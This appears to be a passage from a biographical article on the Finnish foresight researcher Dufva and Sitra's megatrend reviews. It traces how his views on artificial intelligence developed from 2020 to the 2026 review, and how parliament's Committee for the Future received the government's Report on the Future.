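An undated OECD page lists Dufva as a speaker at an OECD event. Dufva has given a keynote on making companies fitter for the future at The Shift, a business event. The talk's outline refers to the weight of the past and the pull of futures, so it probably dates from around the 2023 review. When the 2026 review came out, Dufva discussed it on the evening news of MTV Uutiset, a Finnish broadcaster's news service, and said that lamenting a time of unrest would not make it less gloomy.

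Parliament's Committee for the Future heard from Dufva and Heinonen on the first part of the government's latest Report on the Future. By then, the process had moved in the direction that Dufva and Ahlqvist recommended in 2015. The committee describes the new report as the product of joint and continuous foresight by the ministries, which means the work doesn't have to start over after each election. Parliament had also asked for changes to the process, so the shift can't be credited to the 2015 study alone.

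The committee's summary doesn't attribute most of the experts' comments to individuals. The experts thought the report was of high quality but lacked estimates of how likely its scenarios were, which made it harder to set priorities. The same complaint would apply to Sitra's tensions. The experts also noted that the report paid little attention to changes inside Finland, such as ageing and low birth rates. The 2026 megatrend review is a useful complement because it particularly emphasises population.

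### Artificial intelligence

AI has only gradually become a major subject in Dufva's published work. The 2015 dissertation cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom on existential risk (threats to humanity's survival or long-term potential) but does not include AI among its examples.

#### Dufva's view in 2020

The technology chapter of the 2020 review is Dufva's longest statement on AI as sole author. Dufva expected AI applications to bring the largest technological changes in the short term and to spread through society as the internet had. The reasons were more data, more connections between devices, more computing capacity and better algorithms. Dufva's examples included face recognition, automated traffic, recommendation systems and robots that hold conversations.

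Dufva added that this meant more algorithms that people had taught to do a particular thing, not that AI would become conscious or think like a human. The expectation that AI would spread has held up well, but the description of the technology has not, because the leading models of 2026 are general systems. The same model can write a report, program and work on a research problem. Readers of the chapter could prepare for AI in every service, but hardly for a single system that could do many kinds of expert work.

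The risks Dufva named in 2020 were mostly social and political. As programs are given more power to make decisions, people need to know how the programs work, who is responsible for them and whether their data is biased. New technology may also divide those who can use it from those who can't. Companies and states compete over patents, infrastructure and the rules for AI, and China, the United States and Europe had taken very different approaches. Dufva recommended making society more resilient to surprises from technology, including by maintaining its ability to manage without that technology for a while.

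#### The joint review of 2026

By 2023 the heading for technology was competition over digital power, and in 2026 it became "Artificial intelligence is transforming the foundations of society". In Sitra's summary, Dufva, Kiiski-Kataja and Lähdemäki-Pekkinen argue that AI challenges "knowledge institutions such as research, education and decision-making". This is a broader claim than the 2020 worry about opaque algorithms. For example, if a model can write a student's essay, a school has to reconsider what an essay proves, even if the model is transparent.

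Other parts of the argument are older. According to MTV Uutiset's news story *Sitran raportti* (2026), the review compares the upheaval in education, skills and work to the birth of the internet, and presents the central question as who has the power to decide how people develop and use AI. Dufva made the same comparison and asked nearly the same question six years earlier. Energy use is also a continuing concern. Sitra's *Artificial intelligence is transforming the foundations of society* points to the vast amounts of energy and resources that current applications consume.

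For Finland, the authors see opportunities in higher productivity, competitive advantage and combining AI with other disruptive technologies. They recommend using AI responsibly and with a clear vision. Sitra admits that Finland has not been at the forefront of AI development but thinks it can lead in responsible application, thanks to high trust and earlier investment in digital services. This is a sensible strategy for a small country, but a country that applies other people's models depends on decisions its voters don't control, such as what a model refuses to do, what it costs and when its maker withdraws it. Finnish trust in public institutions doesn't reduce that dependence. The strategy therefore needs an answer to the authors' own question about power, and the summary offers only the general aims of responsibility and vision.

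Neither the summary nor the web page on AI mentions people losing control of advanced AI, or AI causing a catastrophe. Both are short compared with the 97-page review, so they are better evidence of Sitra's priorities than of everything the authors considered. The omission still matters for readers who rely on the short versions. The method could include such a risk as a wild card, which is an unexpected development that could change everything else on the list.

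#### Dufva's separate comments since 2020

Dufva's individual statements on AI since 2020 are brief. In the Valmet interview, Dufva said that AI, like climate change, "is already here" and that people's thinking has yet to catch up with it. In Sitra's press release for the 2026 review, Dufva said that over the next ten years people must find ways to use technology that are sustainable and "increase people's agency", and that Finland could be a forerunner in applying AI responsibly. The web page on AI has almost the same wording, so the comment is better read as the joint position than as a separate view.
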